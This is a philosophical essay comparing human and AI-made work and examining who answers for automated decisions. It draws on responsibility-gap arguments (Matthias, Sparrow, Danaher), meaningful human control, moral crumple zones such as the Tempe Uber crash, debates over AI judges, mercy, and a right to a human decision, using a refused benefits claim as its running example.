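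Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, distinguishes five levels of AI involvement. The lowest is a tool such as automatic object selection in Photoshop. The next three are an algorithm that an artist manipulates closely, a roughly equal collaboration, and a system that does most of the work once a person has set it up. The highest is a system that decides by itself to make art, and no such system existed when she wrote. The AI-generated image that won Jason Allen a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair does not obviously belong to any one level.

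This is a strong case, but some of it proves less than it seems to. The swapped labels show only that the judge can't tell which painting is which, which everyone had already granted. Jurors would also change their verdict if the police kept changing their story about who committed a robbery, but there would still be a fact about who did it. *The Irrelevance of Indistinguishability* makes a similar point with a man who can't tell fool's gold from gold and runs into the street shouting that he is rich. The unknown carving is better evidence that value doesn't depend only on provenance, because much of the carving's value is visible.

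The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true based only on where it came from. It doesn't apply when something's history is part of what is being assessed. For example, a court reasons correctly when it rejects a will because the deceased never signed it.

The charge of favouritism is harder to answer. Minarik accepts that her view is centred on humans but denies that this makes it misguided. She suggests that people may come to value AI creativity if they eventually treat AI systems as members of the community. But that seems to concede the charge, since it makes the value of the work depend on whom people choose to admit to the community.

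A better defence relies on a feature other than being human, such as having thought about the father or having lived through a loss. The woman novelist can have any such feature, so this defence doesn't justify rating her work lower, and there is no good evidence that a current language model has lived through a loss. The defender then has to apply the standard consistently, giving a careless letter no credit just because a human wrote it and giving an AI system credit if it did have the feature.

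Some preferences need no justification. A parent keeps her own child's drawing on the fridge and throws away a better one by another child. Her preference is reasonable, but it would make her a poor judge of a school art competition. A preference for human work might be similar, in which case it is harmless but provides no evidence about which work is better.

When people use tools, provenance is a matter of degree, so it matters which part of the work the person did. The merchant who commissioned the *Mona Lisa* asked for a portrait of his wife, and nobody credits him with painting it. Someone who writes a one-line prompt contributes about as much. Users who spend days refining their prompts have a better claim to credit. Anna Ridler, an artist who uses machine learning herself, dismisses machine pictures made without intent as "essentially wallpaper", in a passage that Chiodo cites.

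### What banknotes prove

Minarik's comparison with counterfeit money does prove that things can differ in value even when nobody can tell them apart. So even if two letters are indistinguishable, they may not be worth the same.

The banknote example doesn't prove much more than that. People want banknotes for what they buy, so the example concerns instrumental value and can't show that history gives anything value for its own sake. The law also determines which banknotes are valid, and no authority has done the same for letters or pictures. Still, someone who thinks of art as a social construct could accept the parallel, as The Creativity Post allows. *The Irrelevance of Indistinguishability* comes close to this view when it treats the difference between human and machine art as something for people to maintain or give up. But on that view, the analogy gives no reason to maintain the difference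 rather than give it up.

Counterfeiting also involves deception. Von Csefalvay points out that only a moral agent can deceive, so "counterfeiting" is a poor word for what a machine does. A person who passes off a model's letter as his own is deceiving someone. But the analogy gives no reason to think less of an AI picture that is honestly labeled, because nobody is deceived.

The analogy fails again once perfect copies are in circulation. The Creativity Post observes that if people know one of two notes is fake and can't tell which, they should accept neither. The genuine note then loses its value, because its value consisted in people accepting it. The colleague's letter is different because he thought about the father, and machine-written letters can't change that, though they can make it harder for the son to know.

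### Five cases

How much a thing's origin matters depends on what people want from it. Each row of this table compares identical human and AI versions and leaves out who is responsible for mistakes.

| Item | How far its value depends on provenance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge calculation | Hardly at all | The bridge stands if the figures are right. An engineer's name is a reason to trust figures that nobody has checked, but adds little once somebody has. |
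| Drug formula | Hardly at all for patients | The molecule acts on the body in the same way. Finding it may be an achievement, which is to the discoverer's credit and makes the drug no better. |
| Student essay | Heavily, but mostly for instrumental reasons | The teacher wants to know what the student can do, and the student is supposed to learn by writing. Few people want the essay for its own sake. |
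| Portrait | Partly | Anyone can enjoy how it looks. Its originality, the painter's achievement and the experience behind it depend on its history. |
| Condolence letter | Very heavily | The son wants somebody to have thought about his father. The words can comfort him without that, but only while he doesn't know. |

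## The argument that someone must answer for a decision

Suppose the woman's disability claim was refused by mistake. Page two of her doctor's report says she needs help with washing and dressing, but this was not taken into account. If the caseworker overlooked the page, the woman can ask the caseworker how it happened, complain about her and be angry with her. If an AI system made the decision, it is much less clear whom the woman should ask or be angry with.

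Greater accuracy would make this complaint less common but would not resolve it. An AI that always made the same decisions as the caseworker would still overlook page two whenever the caseworker did, and there might still be nobody to answer for the mistake.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned it into an argument against autonomous weapons. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

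1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning system sometimes can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The system can't be responsible either.
4. So learning systems cause some harm for which nobody is fairly responsible.
5. For some kinds of act, such as killing in war, somebody must be responsible.
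6. So it is wrong to leave acts of those kinds to such systems.

Matthias thought control normally passes from manufacturer to user through the operating manual. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so a user who follows it can predict the results and takes on responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns while in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody set the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

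A benefits system can be easier to predict than this lift, since the office can stop it from learning after deployment and test it on old claims. The office then knows roughly how often the system is wrong, though not on which claims. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they can't rule out errors, which seems too strict. A manager who deploys a system knowing that it wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred has chosen that risk for the claimants, even if she can't say which of them will be wrongly refused. She may also have chosen which way the system errs. Matthias himself describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. An office makes a similar choice when it decides whether doubtful claims pass or fail.

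Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it has learned from experience, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame an officer for targets that a machine chose for itself. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who aren't fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be held responsible.

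None of this shows that it matters if nobody is responsible. Matthias also described a remotely controlled Mars rover that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is to blame for that, and society bears the cost. Sparrow therefore needed the further premise that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He defended it as the least respect anyone owes an enemy, and added that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The woman whose claim the state refused has lost income rather than a life, but she can likewise demand to know who made the decision and why.

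### What a benefits office can carry

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but later writers have separated several kinds. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on automated vehicles that lists five responsibility gaps, including one where nobody publicly accounts for the harm, one where nobody is to blame and one where nobody pays. In the case of the refusal, it helps to ask which kinds of responsibility the office could bear if no individual made the decision.

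The duty to repair is the easiest to meet. The woman needs the office to reassess her claim and pay what it owes her, and it can do both even if nobody was at fault. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and Danaher suggests insurance funds for harm that follows from delegating decisions to machines.

Legal liability is nearly as easy to assign, at least outside the criminal law. Strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*), so a court could make a firm or a state pay without finding that any employee was careless. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, which are harder to find in an organisation when no individual had them.

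Answerability is harder. To be answerable is to owe a reply when somebody asks for the reasons for a decision. The office can send an official who knows the rules and has the file, and she can explain why claims of this type fail. If the system is opaque, however, she may be unable to say why this claim failed. She could read the file again and decide that the refusal was right after all, but then she has made a new decision, and the reasons she gives are reasons for that one. An office can supply an answerable person in this way after the fact, though only for claimants who appeal. (Caseworkers' accounts of their own decisions aren't always accurate either.)

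Blame is the hardest kind of responsibility to assign to the office. Some philosophers hold that organisations are moral agents, so the woman might reasonably resent the office as a body. But if the engineers tested the system properly, the manager bought the best one available, and the mistake happened anyway, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently. Still, a tired caseworker who overlooked page two would deserve only a little blame, so little is lost if nobody can be blamed for the system's mistake. Much more is lost in Sparrow's example, because a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war-crimes charge. The argument from blame is therefore much stronger against autonomous weapons than against automated benefit decisions. Answerability is a better reason to have a person decide benefit claims.

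### Denying that there is a gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that new technology leaves no gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if responsibility traces back to a person, and if it doesn't, and no one can sensibly blame the machine, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, are also sceptical of the gap, and argue that everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to cope with new technology.

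Tigard is right that people shouldn't look for a culprit when lightning burns down a barn, but an office chooses how it decides benefit claims. If it has arranged things so that nobody can explain a refusal, the woman can object to the arrangement, and telling her that there is nobody to ask doesn't answer her objection. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter to responsibility. That seems right, and it helps to explain why Tigard's argument works better for blame than for answerability. The woman can reasonably ask for reasons even if nobody did anything wrong, in which case her anger may be misplaced.

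Ezio Di Nucci has a different objection, which Danaher also discusses. If hospital managers let a machine divide a budget between treatments and the result is bad, it would be odd to excuse them because they delegated a choice that was theirs to make. Danaher replies that delegation does create some distance from the decision. When two farmers take a land dispute to an arbitrator, they are responsible for going to her but not for what she decides. But the arbitrator is responsible for her ruling, and the machine isn't responsible for its decision, so the comparison does little to excuse the managers.

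A person could also volunteer to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. The head of the benefits agency could do this for every automated refusal. Blaming her would be less unfair than blaming Sparrow's officer, because she agreed to it and probably has the power to correct mistakes. But accepting responsibility wouldn't enable her to tell the woman why page two made no difference.

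Some philosophers think that a machine might one day be responsible for its decisions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes military robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness, and changes the robot's later behaviour in response to criticism, without the robot feeling pain. Semler (2025) defends the possibility more generally in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and that none of these abilities requires conscious experience. If she is right, Sparrow was wrong to make responsibility depend on the capacity to suffer. But Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have these abilities, and she thinks that using moral words correctly is not enough for moral agency, so a benefits office can't rely on her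 argument to pass the blame to its software.

### Danaher's defence of gaps

Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and thinks some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves something wrong. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Even if she chooses well, she has failed the other patient and may feel guilty for years.

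People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by deciding and living with the guilt, or by handing the choice to somebody else. Handing it over usually just moves the distress to that person. For example, social media companies employ moderators to decide what the rest of us see, and the work can be traumatic. Danaher argues that a machine can take over a tragic choice without suffering. The benefit disappears if people insist on tracing responsibility back to a person, so he thinks they should sometimes accept that no one is responsible.

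Danaher limits this delegation to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he worries that people who delegate too much will get worse at moral thinking. One objection is that drawing lots would serve the same purpose. Danaher agrees that it sometimes would, but says that some choices, such as how to fund a group of hospitals, need someone or something to weigh many considerations. Another objection is that companies will call their decisions tragic to escape responsibility for them. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

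The woman's claim isn't a tragic choice, because page two shows that she should have the benefit. The tragic part of a benefits system is deciding how strict the rules should be when there isn't enough money for everyone in need, and ministers and legislators hold office partly to answer for choices like that. The case of the doctor is more persuasive, because guilt does her no good and blaming her would be cruel. But the family of the patient who died may still want to know how the choice was made. Danaher suggests that an opaque system is sometimes preferable for tragic choices because it doesn't reveal how it weighed the options, but that gives up answerability as well as blame. A hospital could spare its doctors the blame and still tell families what the system took into account.

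### Tracking and tracing

The obvious remedy for a lack of human control is to require enough of it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, starting from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if the process behind their action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose severe agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help a person in the street lacks this control, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it.

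Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the program relied on the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system might learn to refuse claims with short medical reports. If doctors usually write more about patients with severe needs, the system could do well on 300 old claims and still refuse a woman whose doctor described her needs in one line on page two.

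Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. With an AI system, someone else may have made the earlier decision. One person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the supplier's engineers know the system does badly with short reports but think checking is the office's job, while the office manager knows she is responsible but thinks the system handles every report well. Then nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

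Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The caseworker who rubber-stamps four hundred refusals a day has 72 seconds for each, assuming an eight-hour day with no breaks. The decisions track the facts exactly as well as they would without her. She does slightly better on tracing, because her name is on the refusals and she probably knows people will blame her for a bad one, but she knows nothing about the problem with short reports.

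Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. If the caseworker realised that 72 seconds was too short and kept quiet, she is partly responsible for what followed. If she told her manager and the manager kept the target, the manager bears more of the responsibility.

On this account, an office with no reviewers could have more meaningful control than an office with hundreds, if its system responds to the right facts and somebody in charge understands it. That is a strong reason not to treat human involvement in each case as the test. But someone can meet both conditions while deliberately doing wrong. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war meets them, because the weapon does what he wants and he knows what he is doing. An office that deliberately tuned its system to refuse valid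 claims would also be in control, and the woman would know whom to blame but still not have her benefit.

### Whether a reviewer closes the gap

Matthias considered having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, and called this the trivial solution. He objected that the lung cancer program was for places without an expert, and that anyone who could supply an expert for every machine wouldn't need the machine. The benefits office faces a milder version of the problem. A reviewer who reads every file in full can answer for the decision, but the office saves little time. If the system pointed to the passage that supports each refusal, checking could be quicker than deciding. This would help the reviewer spot a passage that the system had misread, but she would still have to read the whole file to spot a page that it had ignored.

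Sparrow accepted that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his problem for a while, but he didn't expect it to last, because weapons that wait for a person would lose to weapons that don't. He also noticed that a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide whether to shoot from icons that an AI system has labelled as friend or foe, and it is unclear how far he is responsible if a label is wrong. A reviewer who works from the system's summary of the file is in a similar position. If the summary leaves out page two, her honest explanation of why she approved the refusal will omit it too.

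Other writers agree that a person's presence isn't enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that a supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, operators often have too little information and time, and tend to accept what the machine suggests. An opinion piece, FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, adds that somebody needs the authority to suspend the system. (How often reviewers catch mistakes in practice is a question for experiments.)

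Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. They argue that a person can use an opaque system responsibly without fully understanding it, as long as she knows enough about what it does and has good practical judgment, the ability to see what matters in a situation that no rulebook fully captures. If they are right, responsibility requires less knowledge than Matthias supposed, and a careful reviewer could have enough. But they also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, and reviewing four hundred files a day seems likely to exhaust it.

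An office that adds a reviewer without giving her time, information or authority mainly gains somebody to blame. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the company that designed the system.

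Writers on the subject often discuss the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, the Board found, and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors in one county found no basis for charging Uber with a crime in 2019, and prosecutors in another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment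 in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked and wasn't watching the road. But she had no say in the software, the automatic braking or Uber's decision to cut the number of people in the car from two to one. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so the company carried some of the duty to repair, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

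The caseworker with 72 seconds per file has less control than Vasquez had. The office could discipline the caseworker for missing page two and record her as the person responsible, while the manager who set the target of four hundred files would not have to explain that target to anyone.

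## Arguments from reasons, equal standing and mercy

An office can meet much of the demand for answerability by having an official redo any decision that someone appeals. Some writers think a machine's decision would still lack something, even if a good official would have made exactly the same one. Most of them write about judges rather than caseworkers, because judges must give reasons in public and can send people to prison.

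### The case for judging by results

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that courts should in principle accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuade people at least as often as human judges' opinions do. He proposes a blind contest, named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program only has to do as well as the average contestant, since most litigants don't get the best judge in the country either.

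Volokh wants the opinions to convince the panel that each result is right, because lawyers often admire an argument without believing it. If the program keeps convincing the panel, he thinks, its members can't sensibly call it a bad judge. He would test fact-finding separately, on cases where the organisers already know the truth. That separate test matters for the woman's refusal, because a system that ignored page two of her doctor's report could still write a persuasive letter.

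Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, object that judging means following rules, and that only someone who feels bound by those rules and grew up among people who follow them can do that. Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which hardly anyone would call following a rule. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh would choose Robby. In a footnote, he says that people should have no preference between a human judge and a machine whose decisions always match hers. In his view, a human judge is also a black box and often can't say with confidence why she believed a witness.

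The weak point of Volokh's argument is its reliance on persuasion. A program that picks the result it can defend most persuasively may not pick the right one, and it might be better than any human judge at convincing a panel of something false. Volokh admits that the panel's mistakes could decide the contest when an opinion depends on predicting what a new rule will do. He replies that people have the same trouble choosing human judges, which is true, but human judges aren't built to persuade. This problem doesn't arise in the identical-decision case, because the machine's rulings are the same as a good judge's, so a critic has to object to something other than the results.

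### The Martian and the syntax monster

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to what the machine bases its rulings on. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Martian, who is so good at physics that he can predict everything people do from the positions of particles and the forces between them. The Martian could predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure days ahead while seeing only particles where people see brokers. Afrouzi imagines that people make this Martian a judge.

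Chris wants ten shillings from Tom. The Martian surveys the particles, works out what a human judge's printer would have printed if she had heard the case, and issues that document as his ruling. The ruling orders Tom to pay and cites the same law in the same words as the judge's would have. Tom asks why he has to pay. The true answer is that certain particles and forces would have led the judge's printer to produce an order to pay. That explains where the ruling came from, but it gives Tom no reason why he ought to pay.

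The syntax monster works from texts instead of particles, in a universe where the patterns in existing writing determine all later writing. It finds which patterns of words go together in past texts and both parties' court filings, and uses them to predict the judge's ruling, again without error. Its true answer to Tom is that certain words regularly follow certain other words. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle at either answer and walk away without paying.

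Human judges could give answers of the same kind. A well-known study, which critics have since disputed, linked harsher rulings to judges not having eaten, and Tom would be right to chuckle at a judge who gave hunger as her only ground, too. Normally, though, a judge has a rationale, such as a rule that she thinks Tom broke. She may be mistaken, or the rule may be unjust, but Afrouzi asks only that the decision rest on the kind of reason that could justify it.

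Volokh's machine would attach a justification to every ruling. The Martian and the monster also provide justifications, since they copy the judge's whole text. But Volokh asks only for reasons that support the decision, even if they didn't produce it. Afrouzi thinks this isn't enough. If a court reached a ruling by looking at the planets, a bystander could write a good justification for it, but the court would still have based the ruling on the planets.

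He doesn't think that every job needs a rationale of this kind. The monster could take over an economist's market forecasts, which rest on correlations anyway. It could also write tomorrow's book review for Anna, a literary critic, because he thinks the rationale behind a review doesn't matter. (A reader who wanted to know what Anna thought of the novel might disagree, for the same reason that the son wants the colleague's letter.)

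Volokh could deny that Tom is entitled to chuckle, so Afrouzi needs to explain why the basis for a ruling matters when people can justify the ruling afterwards. He points to cases where nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, or where there isn't one. In those cases, the outcome the court picks is right partly because of how the court picked it, and a procedure that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that tallies word patterns. This argument is persuasive for borderline claims, but less persuasive for a claim like the woman's, where page two settles the matter.

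What a decision rests on usually matters for practical reasons too, as with the system that relied on the length of medical reports. But the monster never makes a mistake, so Afrouzi has to say that the basis matters in itself. His standard is so low that even a tyrant's whim meets it, because a whim is the right kind of answer to Tom's question, even if it is a bad one. He accepts this in a footnote. Most people would still rather be judged by the monster than by the tyrant. Afrouzi can agree, since he never says that a rationale is enough, but the comparison suggests that having one isn't worth much unless the reasons are good.

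### Whether real systems resemble the monster

The monster has no rationale because Afrouzi stipulates that it only predicts. He then says the same of all AI that works from data, now or in the future. One of his examples is a system that flags hate speech by predicting what human moderators would flag. Balagopalan and colleagues, whom he cites, found that such a system does better when the people labelling its training examples judge whether a post breaks the rule, rather than whether it has the features the rule forbids. People are more lenient when judging whether a post breaks the rule. Afrouzi thinks this only makes the system better at predicting human verdicts, and that more data or computing power would do the same.

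Afrouzi assumes this about AI systems without testing it on any of them. The assumption fits the first stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict text, better than the later stage, when it is trained on graders' scores. He would say that in the later stage the model learns to predict what people will regard as right. That is a fair description of training on human ratings, but not of training on problems whose answers a program can check.

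He also seems more generous to people. When someone objects that a judge's reasoning is only neurons firing, he answers that this confuses two levels of description. The neurons correspond to the current in a computer's circuits, and reasoning is what emerges from them. But reasoning might emerge from a model's statistics too. Training rewards correct predictions without fixing how the system makes them, and one good way to predict a judge who applies a rule is to apply the rule. A child who learns sums from worked examples may start by spotting patterns and end up adding. Whether current models do something similar with legal rules is a matter for experiments on how they reach their answers. (Afrouzi cites a consensus that minds, unlike algorithms, don't reduce to the processes beneath them, but philosophers still argue about that.)

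Afrouzi even allows that machines might be conscious and fully understand the rulings they issue, which makes his conclusion harder to accept. If a system understood the rule and saw that Tom had broken it, something would have to stop it from ruling against him for that reason. In the monster's case, what stops it is a stipulation of the example, which doesn't apply to real systems.

Some automated systems apply fixed rules and don't predict anything. A benefits program might give points for each activity that a claimant needs help with and refuse every claim below a threshold, and the office could give that rule as its reason. Afrouzi accepts mechanical rule-following as a good enough basis for a human decision and limits his argument to systems that run on correlations, so his argument should not count against this program. Yet he says that it also counts against payment orders that judges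 copy from software, without considering whether the software simply applies a rule.

The objection that worries him most concerns juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. One answer he sketches is that juries decide only questions of fact, for which correlations are enough. But he recognises that a machine could then decide questions of fact too. Much of the woman's claim is a question of fact, namely whether she needs help with washing and dressing. If this answer is right, the office could let the system decide that part and have a person apply the rules.

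### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) had already made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. One of their two objections is that nobody can write good moral judgment down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't exercise it. Developers don't write such rules for language models, so this objection needs more work before it applies to those models. The other objection is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, so they think there is something wrong with using an autonomous weapon even if it makes no mistakes and attacks exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would.

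They compare it with two human soldiers. One hates an ethnic group, joins the army when that group's country invades, and obeys the laws of war while killing the people he hates. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same laws but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Many people would rather send somebody else, even if the same enemy soldiers would die. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but the three philosophers see a difference between accepting that a few will get in and choosing sociopaths to fight wars.

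The sociopath is closer to a machine than the racist is, because a machine doesn't hate anyone. But people may dislike sending the sociopath because they doubt that he will behave when nobody is watching, even if the example stipulates that he will. That worry is about outcomes. The racist's hatred wrongs the people he kills in a way that a machine can't. The woman might well prefer a machine's refusal to an identical one from a caseworker who despises people on benefits.

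Purves and colleagues describe a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but they don't ask for an absolute ban. Other considerations could outweigh that reason, such as the weapons making fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also hope their objections don't rule out driverless cars, which would have the advantage of making fewer practical mistakes than human drivers. If offices weighed benefit decisions in the same way, a system that wrongly refused noticeably fewer claims could be the better choice even though it had no reasons of its own.

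### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that will survive better machines. They think that the usual one, that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss, will wear thin. Their alternative is role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could also stand in the place of the judged. The argument goes roughly like this:

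1. In a democracy, citizens are equals who govern themselves.
2. A judgment is an act of self-government only if those who make it are open to judgments of the same kind.
3. A machine can't go to prison or lose a benefit.
4. So a machine's judgment isn't an act of self-government, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors can look at the defendant and think that they could have been on trial themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries came about because of it. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

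Unlike Afrouzi's argument, this one doesn't depend on how AI systems work. A machine with perfect moral reasoning would still fail the condition. But many human arrangements seem to fail it too. The caseworker could become disabled and claim the benefit herself, but an official who decides asylum claims in her own country will never need asylum there. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could be inverted, which might cover the official, since she could have been born elsewhere. However, loosening the condition this way gives less assurance to the person whose case is being decided.

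Afrouzi replied in 2023 that the aims of role-reversibility can be met in other ways. Volokh's proposals suggest one way, in which voters elect the experts who choose the AI judges, with a new contest every three years. The voters would live under the decisions of the machines their experts chose, so in a sense they would still govern themselves. But no person in the courtroom would look at the defendant and think, "That could have been me." If that thought matters because it makes people more careful, its absence makes no difference when the decisions are identical. A defender of role-reversibility therefore has to say that the defendant is owed that thought anyway, as an equal.

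Kerr and Mathen argue similarly that a judge has to belong to the community she judges. Afrouzi points out that colonial judges ruled on communities that weren't theirs. This shows that outsiders can judge, but colonial courts are a poor argument for letting them.

### Mercy

In later work, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that mercy can't be automated either. A person shows mercy when she could enforce a penalty or collect a debt and chooses not to. Suppose the benefits office has overpaid a man who forgot to report that he was working longer hours. The rules let the office recover the money, but a caseworker learns that his wife is dying and lets him keep it. A system could learn to waive the same debts. But if it waives every debt with certain features, anyone whose case has them can demand the same treatment, and the waiver starts to look like another rule rather than an act of mercy.

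Volokh accepts that people want a judge to be wise and compassionate, and that they may never call a machine either. He quotes a 1968 Russian song honouring two defence lawyers, which reproaches judges for failing to understand people like themselves. But he distinguishes compassionate judgments from compassionate judges. The panel in his contest could rate the opinions for compassion, and if the machine won, he would accept its judgments. The man who owes the office money keeps it whether a person or the system waives the debt. But if the system waives it, he doesn't have the knowledge that somebody understood his situation and let him off, and in this respect the waiver is more like the condolence letter than the refusal.

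Mercy can also be unfair. The caseworker who spares this man may pursue another who was rude to her on the phone. Volokh lists sympathy for litigants' legally irrelevant life stories among the prejudices AI judges might avoid. An office could automate ordinary claims and still let caseworkers waive debts, but it would have to accept some unequal treatment.

### Dignity and legitimacy

People often say that automated decisions offend human dignity, a term Huq (2020) is wary of in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He cites a survey that found the US Supreme Court using it in five senses, including the status of institutions and personal integrity, and quotes Schopenhauer, who called it the shibboleth of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Anyone who appeals to dignity therefore has to explain what it requires.

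One answer is that people need a chance to be heard. A procedure that gives them no opportunity to explain themselves seems to treat them as if they didn't count, even if nothing they said would have changed the result. A system could ask the woman for her account and use it in the decision, which is enough if being heard means only that what she says can affect the outcome. But it may instead mean that another person listens, which a machine can't provide. This second meaning is closer to what people want from a day in court, though a caseworker who decides claims on paper doesn't do much listening either.

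Danaher makes a different argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. Public decisions bind people who disagree with them, so the procedures for making them have to be legitimate. Danaher thinks this requires that people can take part in the procedures and understand them. Algorithms that nobody can follow threaten both, even if they produce better results. His argument resembles an old objection to rule by experts, that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

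Claimants don't take much part in a human benefits office either, and few of them understand how it works. But they can usually find someone who understands it, and voters can press a minister to change the rules. If the office replaced its caseworkers with a system that made identical decisions, claimants would notice no difference at first. But when the public wanted to know why the office treated a group of claimants as it did, no official could tell them.

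Some writers go further and hold that the law has a moral claim on citizens only if it lets them take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doesn't find this argument compelling, but he admits he can't fully answer it without a theory of what makes a state legitimate.

### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, and Huq examines whether anything could justify a general right of this kind. He first has to define that right. People already shape nearly every AI system in use, so the right means something only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the system has assessed the individual.

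The first possible ground is accuracy. In Huq's account, American law doesn't promise anyone a correct decision, only a process with an acceptable rate of error. He thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. He cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that machine-led decisions could cut reoffending among people released after domestic violence charges from 20% to 10%, though other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals. Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective system for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The city went back to having people decide, and found far fewer.

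Overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose a bail system assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and that 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second would reoffend if released. In each group, the system flags 80% of these people, and one in five of all the people it flags is harmless. It therefore wrongly flags 100 of the 500 harmless people in the first group (20%) and 40 of the 800 in the second (5%). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in the first is four times as likely to get one. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the system makes mistakes, nobody can equalise all the error rates at once. Huq takes this problem very seriously, but points out that human judges face it too and may add more errors.

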